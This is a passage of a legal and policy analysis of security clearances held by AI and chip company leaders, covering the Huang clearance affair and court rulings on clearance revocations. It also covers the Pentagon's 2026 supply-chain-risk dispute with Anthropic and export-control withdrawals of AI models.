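In his defense, Huang testified that he never thought Alice Huang was a spy, and that nobody in the government had given him a "defensive briefing", the standard warning to someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. If intelligence officers suspected her while he held a Q clearance, it is odd that they didn't warn him. They may have kept silent to protect an investigation, or the people who suspected her may not have known that he was cleared. Either way, one of the main arguments for clearing company leaders is that the government can then warn them about spies, and in this case it apparently did not.

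Suspicion of Huang also crosses party lines, which makes it less likely to be a pretext. Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the two House committees, accused him of "willful blindness" about national security in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, told Huang that he did not believe a single word Huang said. All three criticised Huang even though a president of their own party had just helped him back into his job.

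### The charge of a double standard

Taylor has a personal interest in the comparison. He wrote an anonymous newspaper article and a book criticising Trump during the first term, and Trump suspended his clearance on the same day as he acted against Krebs. Taylor complains that he lost his clearance for criticism alone, whereas Trump apparently let Huang keep one after intelligence officials told the president about the affair. Taylor published this on 4 December, apparently a few hours before Wright's interview. The title's claim that Huang "kept his" clearance has not held up, but a narrower version of the charge still stands because Huang held the clearance throughout the affair.

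Half of the charge is easy to support. Trump's stated reasons for acting against Krebs were mostly complaints about his public statements, which do not count as grounds under the guidelines, and in Monaco's case he gave no specifics. This holds regardless of how rigorously officials treated Huang.

The other half depends on who knew about the affair, and when. Officials can show favour only by overlooking something they know about. Huang had not reported the relationship, so the Energy Department's security staff may not have known about it until newspapers reported it. Intelligence agencies often keep such suspicions to themselves. But if someone at the White House knew of a serious concern and told the department to leave the clearance alone, that would clearly be the leniency that makes an executive dependent on officials.

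Senators have focused on Huang's motives for staying close to Trump. Under questioning, he admitted giving $25 million towards the president's White House ballroom and attending a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, according to the Associated Press account in JC Post's *Nvidia CEO divulges shocking details about his affair and chip sales* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, accused him of a "cozy, backscratching" relationship with the president that had compromised national security. The payments give the public good reason to be suspicious, but they don't show that anyone interfered with the clearance. Trump also had an obvious motive for helping Nvidia that was unrelated to the payments, because so many Americans own its shares.

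Trump's treatment of the investigation is more troubling. During the Senate hearing, he posted that any inquiry into Nvidia and its leadership should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang must be allowed to carry on if it found nothing important. He did not extend that presumption to Krebs, whose clearance he revoked before the review had begun, or to the SentinelOne employees, whom he accused of nothing. Huang's and Krebs's cases differ in many ways, but it is fair to compare how Trump treated each man before an inquiry.

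Records could settle much of the uncertainty about Huang's clearance. In *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions*, Cash (2026), a former CIA lawyer who also worked at the Energy Department, suggests that Congress ask which agency judged Huang eligible, what duties justified his access, and whether anyone directed an exception or continued his access after the reason for it changed. Congress could also ask whether any security officer recommended a suspension, and what happened to that recommendation. Committees can read the answers in private if the details are classified.

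### Running Nvidia without a clearance

By 4 December, Huang had led one of the world's most important AI suppliers for 11 days without a clearance. Nobody had reported that a laboratory had stopped work or that a contract had ended. At a conference in Washington on 2 December, he had called collaboration with the government "really important". A company can evidently keep supplying the government for at least a short time after its chief executive loses a clearance, but supercomputer contracts run for years, and any disruption might take months to appear.

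Whether Nvidia can do this indefinitely depends on facts that are not public, including, as Cash notes, whether Nvidia or a subsidiary holds a facility clearance and whether Huang was the senior management official. If he was, the company may have to give that role to someone else. If a subsidiary with its own cleared managers does the classified work, his absence may hardly matter. Nvidia's engineers can also work on classified designs at government sites, so the company does not need to store any classified material.

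The loss of the clearance does little to reduce the risks that most concern Congress. Huang has conceded that smugglers have taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and Nvidia is investigating whether Megaspeed was involved. Teter put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in 2025, after it seemed unwilling to let inspectors look inside all of its boxes. Huang's decisions about customers and the confidential information on his devices are part of Nvidia's ordinary business, and he still controls both as he did when he held a Q clearance.

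The clearance should also not be blamed for Nvidia's present difficulties, since investors would have had plenty to worry about even if Huang had never visited Los Alamos. The company's shares fell by more than 9 per cent between his return and the Senate hearing, but AI shares in general were falling then. On 4 December Nvidia told regulators that it could not file its quarterly report on time, that it had found material weaknesses in its financial controls, and that its internal inquiry now covered possible breaches of export rules.

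Huang may not want the clearance back. To apply, he would have to describe the relationship in detail on a form where a deliberate lie is a crime, and let investigators question his colleagues, including a general counsel who has already contradicted him before Congress. He gains little by giving officials that information as long as cleared staff can do the laboratory work. A clearance also would not protect him if the president, who helped him regain his job, publicly withdrew his support.

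## When courts review a clearance decision

Someone who loses a clearance can sue the government and will most want a judge to decide whether they can be trusted with secrets, but American judges nearly always leave that decision to the executive branch. Judges are fairly willing to check whether officials followed the required procedure. They disagree about whether to review claims that officials acted from a motive the Constitution forbids, such as punishing speech. To decide whether a stated security worry was a pretext, a judge usually has to ask whether the worry was reasonable, which comes very close to deciding whether the person can be trusted.

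The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the cases of Mark Zaid and the four law firms on 14 May 2026. It does not appear to have ruled yet. In *Will the Big Cowering Law Firms Now Stand Up to Trump*, Michaels (2026) wrote on 5 November that the firms' cases were still on appeal.

### Greene v. McElroy (1959)

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his clearance, accusing him of associating with communists. Officials relied partly on informants whose names and statements they kept from him. His company could not use a general manager barred from its classified work, so it dismissed him. He found no other job in aeronautics and went to work as a draughtsman for much less money.

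The Supreme Court ruled in Greene's favour, holding that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised the Pentagon to take away a man's livelihood without letting him confront and cross-examine his accusers. The justices did not decide whether Greene was trustworthy, or whether the Constitution itself gave him a right to cross-examination. President Eisenhower responded the next year with Executive Order 10865, which granted that right to contractors' staff, with exceptions.

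Greene's case is the Supreme Court clearance case closest to an AI chief executive's, because he helped run a private company and lost his post through a decision by its customer. But the ruling offers little protection against a determined president, who can remove the defect the justices found by explicitly authorising a harsh procedure.

### Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988)

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record, considered his reply, confirmed the refusal and dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears complaints from civil servants. The Supreme Court had to decide what it called the "narrow question" of whether the law allowed the board to review the reasons for refusing the clearance.

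The Court held that the board had no authority to review the substance of a clearance denial. A clearance decision is a prediction about how someone might behave under pressure, and the justices thought an outside body without security expertise could not reasonably review it. They also held that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". The board could still check whether the Navy had actually denied the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether Egan had received the procedure he was due.

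Egan did not accuse the Navy of punishing him for his opinions, and his case concerned an administrative board's powers under a statute. Lower courts have since applied the ruling far more widely. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium, calls it the cornerstone of judicial deference in clearance cases. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes a federal appeals court applying it even to a retaliation claim that a contractor's former employee brought under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. An executive whose board dismisses her over a lost clearance may therefore be unable to avoid the Egan ruling by suing the company.

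The justices wrote that courts are reluctant to interfere in national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so a statute could give judges a larger role in reviewing clearance decisions.

### Webster v. Doe (1988)

Four months after Egan, the Supreme Court decided the case of a CIA technician, known as John Doe, whom the agency had dismissed after he told it he was gay. The law let the CIA's director dismiss anyone whenever he thought it "necessary or advisable" in the national interest. The Court held that this wording was too broad for a judge to review whether the director had used this power sensibly. But Doe could still argue in court that his dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly taken that right away.

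People who lose clearances often rely on this case. Kelli-ann Reilly, a former FBI financial analyst who had held a Top Secret clearance for over 26 years, cited it in the *Reilly v. Bondi Amended Complaint* (2025) to argue that courts can hear retaliation claims despite their usual deference. She accused the FBI of applying a political litmus test and spreading falsehoods about her mental stability. According to *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That Security Clearance Process Was Used*, the Florida judge held that *Egan* barred her constitutional claims.

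Webster is hard to apply to clearance decisions because it concerned a dismissal under a statute. A judge can accept that the Constitution limits whom the CIA may dismiss and still hold that it gives courts no way to review the president's decisions about who may see secrets. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether a court may hear a claim that officials revoked a clearance to punish speech.

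### How the D.C. Circuit separates method from judgement

Most challenges to a president's clearance decisions reach the courts in Washington, so the D.C. Circuit's reading of Egan matters more than any other. In 1993, in National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg, a union objected that the Pentagon's clearance questionnaire invaded employees' privacy and forced them to incriminate themselves. The government replied that Egan barred courts from reviewing any clearance matter. The judges disagreed because the union was challenging how officials gathered information, not whether anyone deserved a clearance.

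In Rattigan v. Holder (2012), FBI official Wilfred Rattigan claimed that colleagues had reported him as a security risk to retaliate for his complaints of discrimination. The FBI's security staff investigated, and he kept his clearance. The D.C. Circuit held that courts could not review the security staff's decisions, but could hear a claim that another employee had prompted the investigation with information the employee knew was false. The judges required deliberate falsehood so that people would still report honest suspicions. Rattigan could not prove that anyone had knowingly lied, and he lost the case in 2015.

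Lee v. Garland (2024) is the government's best precedent. Jason Lee lost his FBI clearance after failing three lie-detector tests, and then lost his job. Lee blamed the revocation on his race, national origin and protected speech, Judge Gregory Katsas recounts in *An opinion was released in case 20-5221, Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*. The court held that it could not review any of these claims, including the constitutional ones. Without guidance from Congress, it saw no workable standard for judging whether a clearance decision was right. In 2018, Katsas had questioned whether Egan applied to constitutional claims at all, as Goldberg notes in the Yale Law Journal.

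In Washington, then, an official who follows the ordinary procedure and reaches an individual decision is probably safe from a lawsuit over motive. If the president revokes a critic's clearance in a one-line memorandum, the critic has a case. But the critic probably has none if adjudicators revoke it after spending six months on the critic's old debts, even if a senior official started the review out of spite. The exception is a review that an official started with a deliberate lie.

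### Retaliation claims in other courts

Appeals courts elsewhere have mostly ruled the same way. In April 2026, in Shiba v. Mullin, the Seventh Circuit in Chicago ruled against a Homeland Security employee who claimed that a clearance dispute was a cover for retaliation. According to the opinion, available on FindLaw, the judges took his allegations as true at that stage but found that testing the alleged pretext would have meant second-guessing the department's reasons.

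The Energy Department won a similar case in 2010. It had revoked the clearance of Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born American physicist who believed officials were punishing him for his religion and his criticism of the government. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Third Circuit upheld the revocation and cited Egan. But the court accepted that judges may hear constitutional complaints about the revocation process.

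Many AI companies are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. In Dorfmont v. Brown (1990), that court allowed a Hughes Aircraft employee to bring constitutional claims over her clearance, but held that due process did not protect it because she had no liberty or property interest in it. An executive in San Francisco would probably do better to sue in Washington, where the responsible officials have their offices.

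Judges defer much less when the decision is not about a clearance. In April 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld a jury's verdict for a security officer at the Idaho National Laboratory (Christen 2026, *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC*). The company that manages the laboratory had revoked his certificate of fitness for duty and dismissed him, and he sued for disability discrimination. The work was sensitive because the laboratory stores spent nuclear fuel, but a jury still heard the dispute. If Congress required AI chief executives to pass a fitness test that did not involve classified information, the government might find it harder to rely on *Egan*.

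### The four law firm rulings

In May and June 2025, four judges struck down Trump's orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. All four found that he had violated the First Amendment, which protects speech and petitions to the courts. They could decide that question fairly directly for the penalties involving contracts, buildings and clients, but for the clearances, each judge first had to explain why Egan and Lee did not bar review.

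The reasons for the rulings overlap but differ in emphasis. The table gives the date of each ruling and its reasoning as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described it in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025).

| Firm | Judge and date | Why the judge could review the clearance suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | Beryl Howell, 2 May 2025 | Trump applied a discriminatory policy to a whole group, and did so in the "national interest", which is broader than national security |
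| Jenner & Block | John Bates, 23 May 2025 | Courts may hear constitutional claims about the process, though not about the merits of one person's clearance |
| WilmerHale | Richard Leon, 27 May 2025 | The firm was challenging the president's lack of process, and courts owe no unlimited deference to "national interest" |
| Susman Godfrey | Loren AliKhan, 27 June 2025 | Lee does not cover a blanket decision "divorced from national security concerns" |

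Howell also found that in every precedent the government cited where a court had refused to review an individual decision, expert examiners had assessed that person and made findings. Nobody had done this for the law firms' staff. The Stanford symposium calls her approach a "limited workaround", and a more careful president could easily avoid it. An order that named a few lawyers, cited one of the 13 guidelines for each and sent the cases to adjudicators would look much more like the decisions that courts decline to review.

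Leon rejected some of WilmerHale's claims, according to the Department of Justice's appeal brief (2026). The firm still won a permanent injunction, so those rejections had little practical effect.

### Zaid's injunction

Judge Amir Ali examined the clearance question more closely because Zaid had lost little besides his clearance. On 23 December 2025 he ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance while the case continued. He started from the government's admission that it had given Zaid no process at all. No security officer had formed an opinion of Zaid, so Zaid was not asking a judge to overrule one.

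Ali, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, found that Zaid would probably win on three grounds. One was First Amendment retaliation, which required Zaid to show that he had engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness, and that the activity caused the response. The government hardly contested the first two points. It suggested that protecting secrets was an obvious alternative explanation for the revocation, but Ali found this not credible because Trump's memorandum never mentioned national security. Ali concluded that the sole reason was Zaid's work for whistleblowers and other clients.

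The second ground was due process. Losing a clearance can violate a person's constitutional liberty if the government both damages the person's reputation and shuts them out of their career, but the loss alone does not. Zaid could not represent many of his clients without a clearance, and had turned new ones away. The Director of National Intelligence had also issued a press release accusing him and others of having "abused public trust for political purposes". In an ordinary revocation, officials tell the employer but say nothing publicly, which leaves the person's reputation largely intact for legal purposes.

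Ali's remaining ground was the right of Zaid's clients to choose their lawyer. One of them swore that he trusted no other lawyer with the relevant experience. This ground would rarely help an AI executive, who has customers but no legal clients.

Zaid's other claims survived the government's motion to dismiss. One was that the agencies had broken their own rules, including both executive orders on clearances. The government argued that those rules do not bind the president and that his memorandum superseded them. Ali noted that Trump had told agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which he thought plausibly included the rules on notice and reply. A president could easily avoid this problem by omitting the phrase or openly suspending the rules.

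The injunction covers only the summary revocation of Zaid's clearance. It does not declare him trustworthy or protect the 14 other people named in the same memorandum. In January 2026 the government told the judge it would comply, but left open whether agencies could revoke the clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. If they gave him notice, considered his reply and then decided against him, he would at least know what they accused him of, but *Lee* would probably prevent him from challenging their motive.

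### The government's side of the appeal

The D.C. Circuit consolidated the law firms' cases and heard them alongside Zaid's, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains. The foundation, a legal group that generally favours business, filed a brief supporting the firms. Follansbee, Spitzer and Michelman's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) supported Zaid on behalf of civil liberties groups that often disagree with the foundation.

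The government argues that the Constitution gives the president authority over access to secrets. Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026) summarises the government's brief as arguing that Ali had intruded on that authority. On this view, presidents created the ordinary procedure as a convenience for their subordinates and do not need it when they decide personally. The government also asked Ali to treat the memorandum itself as an individual judgement about Zaid.

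Lee strongly supports this argument. If courts cannot ask whether the FBI revoked a clearance because of race, it is hard to see why they could ask the same about the president, who has more authority than the FBI. Law360 reported that the government's lawyer accepted that courts could not review a revocation even if it was based on race, religion or a refused bribe. He argued that a remedy would have to come from somewhere else, such as Congress, an election or, for a bribe, a criminal court, so he did not have to defend such a revocation as lawful.

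### The reply from Zaid and the law firms

The firms answer that nobody made the kind of judgement Egan protects. Their lawyer, Paul Clement, told the court that Trump had used a "blunderbuss" and skipped the careful 13-step analysis officials normally carry out, according to Bloomberg Government. In WilmerHale's brief, he called the order against the firm "draconian" retaliation for its clients and opinions, Bloomberg Law reports.

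In its 1987 brief in Egan's case, the government told the Supreme Court that the board could examine whether an agency had procedures for revoking clearances and had followed them. It also accepted that a decision might be invalid if the employee had received no notice, reasons or chance to respond. Ali quoted this passage against the government, which now defends revocations made without any of the three. The concession does not bind the courts, but it suggests that Egan had a narrower meaning when the justices decided it.

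Egan contains two reasons for judges to defer on clearances, and how far they should defer depends on which one they rely on. The first is that security officers are better at predicting who will leak, which gives judges no reason to defer when no security officer has made a prediction. The second is that the Constitution gives the president this power, in which case his expertise and procedure hardly matter. The firm-wide suspensions are especially difficult to defend on grounds of expertise, since Trump could not have considered the reliability of hundreds of people whose names he probably did not know. Zaid's revocation is slightly easier to defend because Trump named him and had a low opinion of him, but contempt for a lawyer's clients is a poor substitute for assessing whether the lawyer is a security risk.

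A panel of three judges cannot overrule the D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions, so this panel has to reconcile Lee with Greenberg and Rattigan. Neomi Rao, the panel's one Trump appointee, questioned whether precedent left the court room to resolve the clearance dispute, Bloomberg Government reports. The other two judges, Sri Srinivasan and Cornelia Pillard, are Obama appointees. The firms have the stronger argument on the blanket suspensions, but their advantage is less clear there than on contracts and buildings. If the panel struck down the other penalties and revived the clearance sections, the firms would keep most of what they won, but Zaid would lose nearly everything he won.

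Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary whom the Pentagon accuses of a leak, may be a harder case for critics of these revocations. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reports that he planned to sue with others who had lost clearances, and that Zaid would represent him. If the Pentagon gave him reasons and a chance to reply, his position would be much like Lee's. If it skipped those steps, he could challenge the procedure, but the Pentagon could still reach the same conclusion after a judge ordered a proper review.

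### The dismissed intelligence officers

In July 2026 another appeals court enforced procedural rights in a national security case without reviewing anyone's loyalty. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wanted to dismiss 19 intelligence officers who had been assigned to diversity programmes. Reuters' *Fourth Circuit prevents firing of 19 intelligence officers assigned to DEI programs* (2026) reports that the court voted two to one to uphold an injunction requiring the agencies to let the officers seek other posts and appeal internally before losing their jobs.

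Judge Berner wrote the majority opinion in *Doe v. Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2026), which relied on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented and warned about the precedent. In August the agencies asked the court to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *Intel Agencies Want 4th Circuit To Rehear Split Panel’s DEIA Worker Firing* (2026). They wanted to regain the power to dismiss the officers without those steps or a judge's approval.

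The ruling concerns employment, so it does not settle whether a president may withdraw a clearance without process. An AI chief executive also has no government job to be reassigned to. The decision is still useful to her as an example of how a court can limit its role in this field. The judges required a fair chance to keep the job but left the agencies to decide who was suitable for it.

### What an AI executive could prove

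Helen Pruitt is the hypothetical chief executive who told a newspaper that the government was deploying AI weapons recklessly. If she sued, her chances would depend more on how officials ended her access than on why they ended it.

| How Pruitt loses access | What she would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The president revokes her clearance in a public memorandum | The interview caused the revocation | The D.C. Circuit may hold that courts cannot review it |
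| Adjudicators revoke it after a full review | Officials broke the required procedure | Lee probably rules out a claim about motive |
| An official starts the review with a false report | The official knew the report was false | Rattigan concerned employment discrimination, not political speech |
| The department decides that she has no need for access | The decision was punishment for the interview | The executive order makes the department's judgement "conclusive" |
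| An official threatens her clearance and does nothing more | The threat happened and was coercive | She has little evidence and still has her clearance |

The public memorandum gives her the best case, because a president who wants other executives to notice the punishment has to make it public. She could show that the memorandum came soon after the interview, that it mentioned her opinions, and that nobody had assessed her. Krebs could have made much the same argument in 2025.

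She would also have to show that officials had no genuine reason that would have led them to make the same decision anyway. If she had failed to report a large foreign investment, the government would cite that failure. An executive with Huang's history would struggle to win a retaliation case even after insulting the president on television, because a judge could easily believe that a secret relationship with a suspected spy was reason enough for the decision.

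Pruitt's due process claim would depend on her business as well as her reputation. If she ran Brightwater, the hypothetical company with 40 per cent of its business in classified contracts, she could argue, as Greene did, that the government had driven her out of her field. The leader of Ashdown, who would keep the job and lose a few contracts, could hardly claim to have lost a career. Pruitt would also have to prove that the government accused her publicly, which she could not do if officials withdrew her access quietly.

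Pruitt might also be able to challenge the quiet withdrawal on another ground. Judges defer to security staff because predicting a leak takes expertise, but deciding that a testing contract no longer needs Pruitt involves no prediction about her. In Rattigan, the D.C. Circuit limited its absolute bar on review to decisions by trained security personnel, and her lawyers could argue that a programme manager's spiteful decision falls outside it. The argument is credible, but the government would reply that deciding who needs a secret is as much a part of controlling secrets as deciding who can be trusted with one.

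Pruitt's claim over the threat alone would rest on a different precedent, National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). In that case, a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with the gun lobby. The Supreme Court held that an official may not use state power to coerce private parties into punishing speech the official dislikes. Pruitt could argue that a threat to her clearance is the same kind of coercion, but she would need a message, a recording or a witness, because the official would dispute her account of a private remark.

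Like the law firms, the company could bring its own claim if officials also cancelled its contracts or pressured its customers. Those claims avoid *Egan*, though judges can still defer to the government. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided D.C. Circuit panel accepted the Pentagon's security grounds for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain.

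### How long a case would take

Zaid's case is the best guide to how long court review takes. He sued on 5 May 2025 and won an injunction 232 days later, according to Petrillo, Vandergriff and Moore's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). Most of that wait came after the 27 June hearing, where the judge questioned the government's lawyer. Zaid was without his clearance for 291 days, from Trump's memorandum to the government's promise to comply. The injunction was only temporary relief, and the appeal was still undecided more than 18 months after he sued.

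The law firms recovered their clearances in 57 to 79 days. Their cases moved faster partly because the orders themselves contained the facts and the judges could rule on the other penalties at the same time. Pruitt might recover hers as quickly if the president targeted her whole company in one document.

A company leader challenging an ordinary revocation would take much longer to reach a judge, who might expect her to finish the agency's own appeal process first. If that appeal took 295 days, as in the Energy Department example, and the court then took 232 days, as it did for Zaid, she would wait 527 days for a first ruling. Her board would probably replace her before the judge considered the case.

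An executive could ask for an emergency order, although WilmerHale did not get one for its clearances. Zaid waited nearly two months before asking for an injunction, and Judge Ali did not hold the delay against him. An executive whose contracts were at stake could not wait that long.

### What a court could order

An executive who won in court would probably get her clearance back on its previous terms until officials gave her a proper review. The judge could require officials to give her notice, reasons and a chance to reply, and could forbid the agencies from relying on the unlawful memorandum. The judge would ordinarily direct the order at agency officials, since judges are very reluctant to issue one against a president personally.

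A court would almost certainly not declare Pruitt trustworthy or order an agency to clear her permanently, and it would be reluctant to order the department to give her access to particular secrets. She could therefore regain her clearance and still not be invited to the testing work. To change that, she would have to prove that the department was excluding her because of the interview, which would mean a second dispute with weaker evidence.

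An injunction also would not make her board rehire her or bring back contracts that customers had moved elsewhere. Zaid told the court that he would have to disclose even an unlawful revocation on future clearance applications, so hers would come up in her next background check. The injunction would protect only her, so colleagues who lost access in the same way would have to join the lawsuit or bring their own.

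Compensation for a lost clearance is harder to win than the clearance itself. In Egbert v. Boule (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over retaliation against their speech, and presidents are immune from damages for their official acts. The whistleblower law provides some compensation, but it does not cover statements made in a newspaper interview. But in 1964, 11 years after the Navy took away Greene's clearance, the Supreme Court held that an old Pentagon regulation entitled him to his lost earnings.

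## Clearances compared with other government powers over AI companies

A government that wants to punish an AI company has stronger tools than revoking the chief executive's security clearance. It can ban the company's products from military systems, force the company to withdraw a model, or decide which customers can use one. American officials did all of this in 2026, and in 2025 the president told the head of a chipmaker to resign. Officials who already have these tools may gain very little extra leverage from their power over clearances.

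### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was an established military supplier when the dispute began. The Pentagon had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce them.

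In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

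Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* pointed out that Hegseth's instruction, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

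After Hegseth's announcement, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal finding the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, and Anthropic received the formal letter that day. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter was much narrower than the announcement and covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

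### The reasons on each side

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

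Anthropic answered that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before deploying it. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude if it distrusted the model.

The military has good reason not to depend on a supplier that might object halfway through an operation, and Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. That is a sound argument for ending the contract, but it does little to justify telling contractors to drop Anthropic in their unrelated business, which would not have made any military system safer. The government's conduct also suggests it was less worried than it claimed. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it.

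### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The older law, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and gives a company excluded under it 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

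In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo made the retaliation finding easier, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

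The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, in an opinion written by Judge Katsas and joined by Judge Rao.

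Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. Under the 2018 act, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its functions, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use an old version forever. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic later replied to the evidence and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

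Judge Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she took it to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress had in mind a company that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the same label.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also raises her concern. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court, so its alarm is predictable, but the problem is real. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on the majority's reading, almost any of them could become a supply chain risk by insisting on a restriction the Pentagon dislikes. The secretary would have wide freedom to choose which ones to treat that way.

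The two courts can both be right about the definitions because the laws differ, as the D.C. Circuit noted, but their accounts of motive cannot both be right. The government stressed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, but the company had also kept its two restrictions for about two years without punishment. What changed in February 2026 was that Anthropic publicly refused a demand, which makes the refusal and the speech very hard to separate. Of the two accounts, Lin's fits Michael's memo better.

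For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands and the one under section 3252 does not. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

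### Anthropic's own clearances

Lin's detailed account of the dispute mentions no threat to the clearances of Anthropic's staff or to the company's facility clearance. Anthropic would have had strong reason to tell her about such a threat, so officials probably did not make one openly. A private remark to one employee, however, might never have reached the court.

The Pentagon could have suspended the clearance of the company's senior manager, but officials had a practical reason not to. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement, and supporting classified systems requires cleared people.

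Anthropic could still lose its clearances because of the designation, since they depend on it having classified work. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency sent the company stop-work orders. If enough customers leave, Anthropic's people could lose their clearances without any official judging their fitness to hold them.

### Withdrawing models and choosing customers

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

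Export controls restrict what may go abroad or to foreign citizens, but this directive suspended all access to the two models. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law that normally lets courts review agency decisions. A company can still raise constitutional claims, but the restriction may ruin a product launch before a judge hears them.

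The June action may have been a sincere response to the models' capabilities. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which makes it less likely that officials were just continuing their quarrel with Anthropic. However, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal website Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A company that needs the government's permission to release its next model has good reason to avoid antagonizing officials.

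Officials also gained influence over who receives new models. Anthropic had chosen the organisations that could use Mythos to find flaws in their own software, and OpenAI had run a similar programme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says that in July the government began deciding which companies got access, citing a CNBC report based on two unnamed people. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary.

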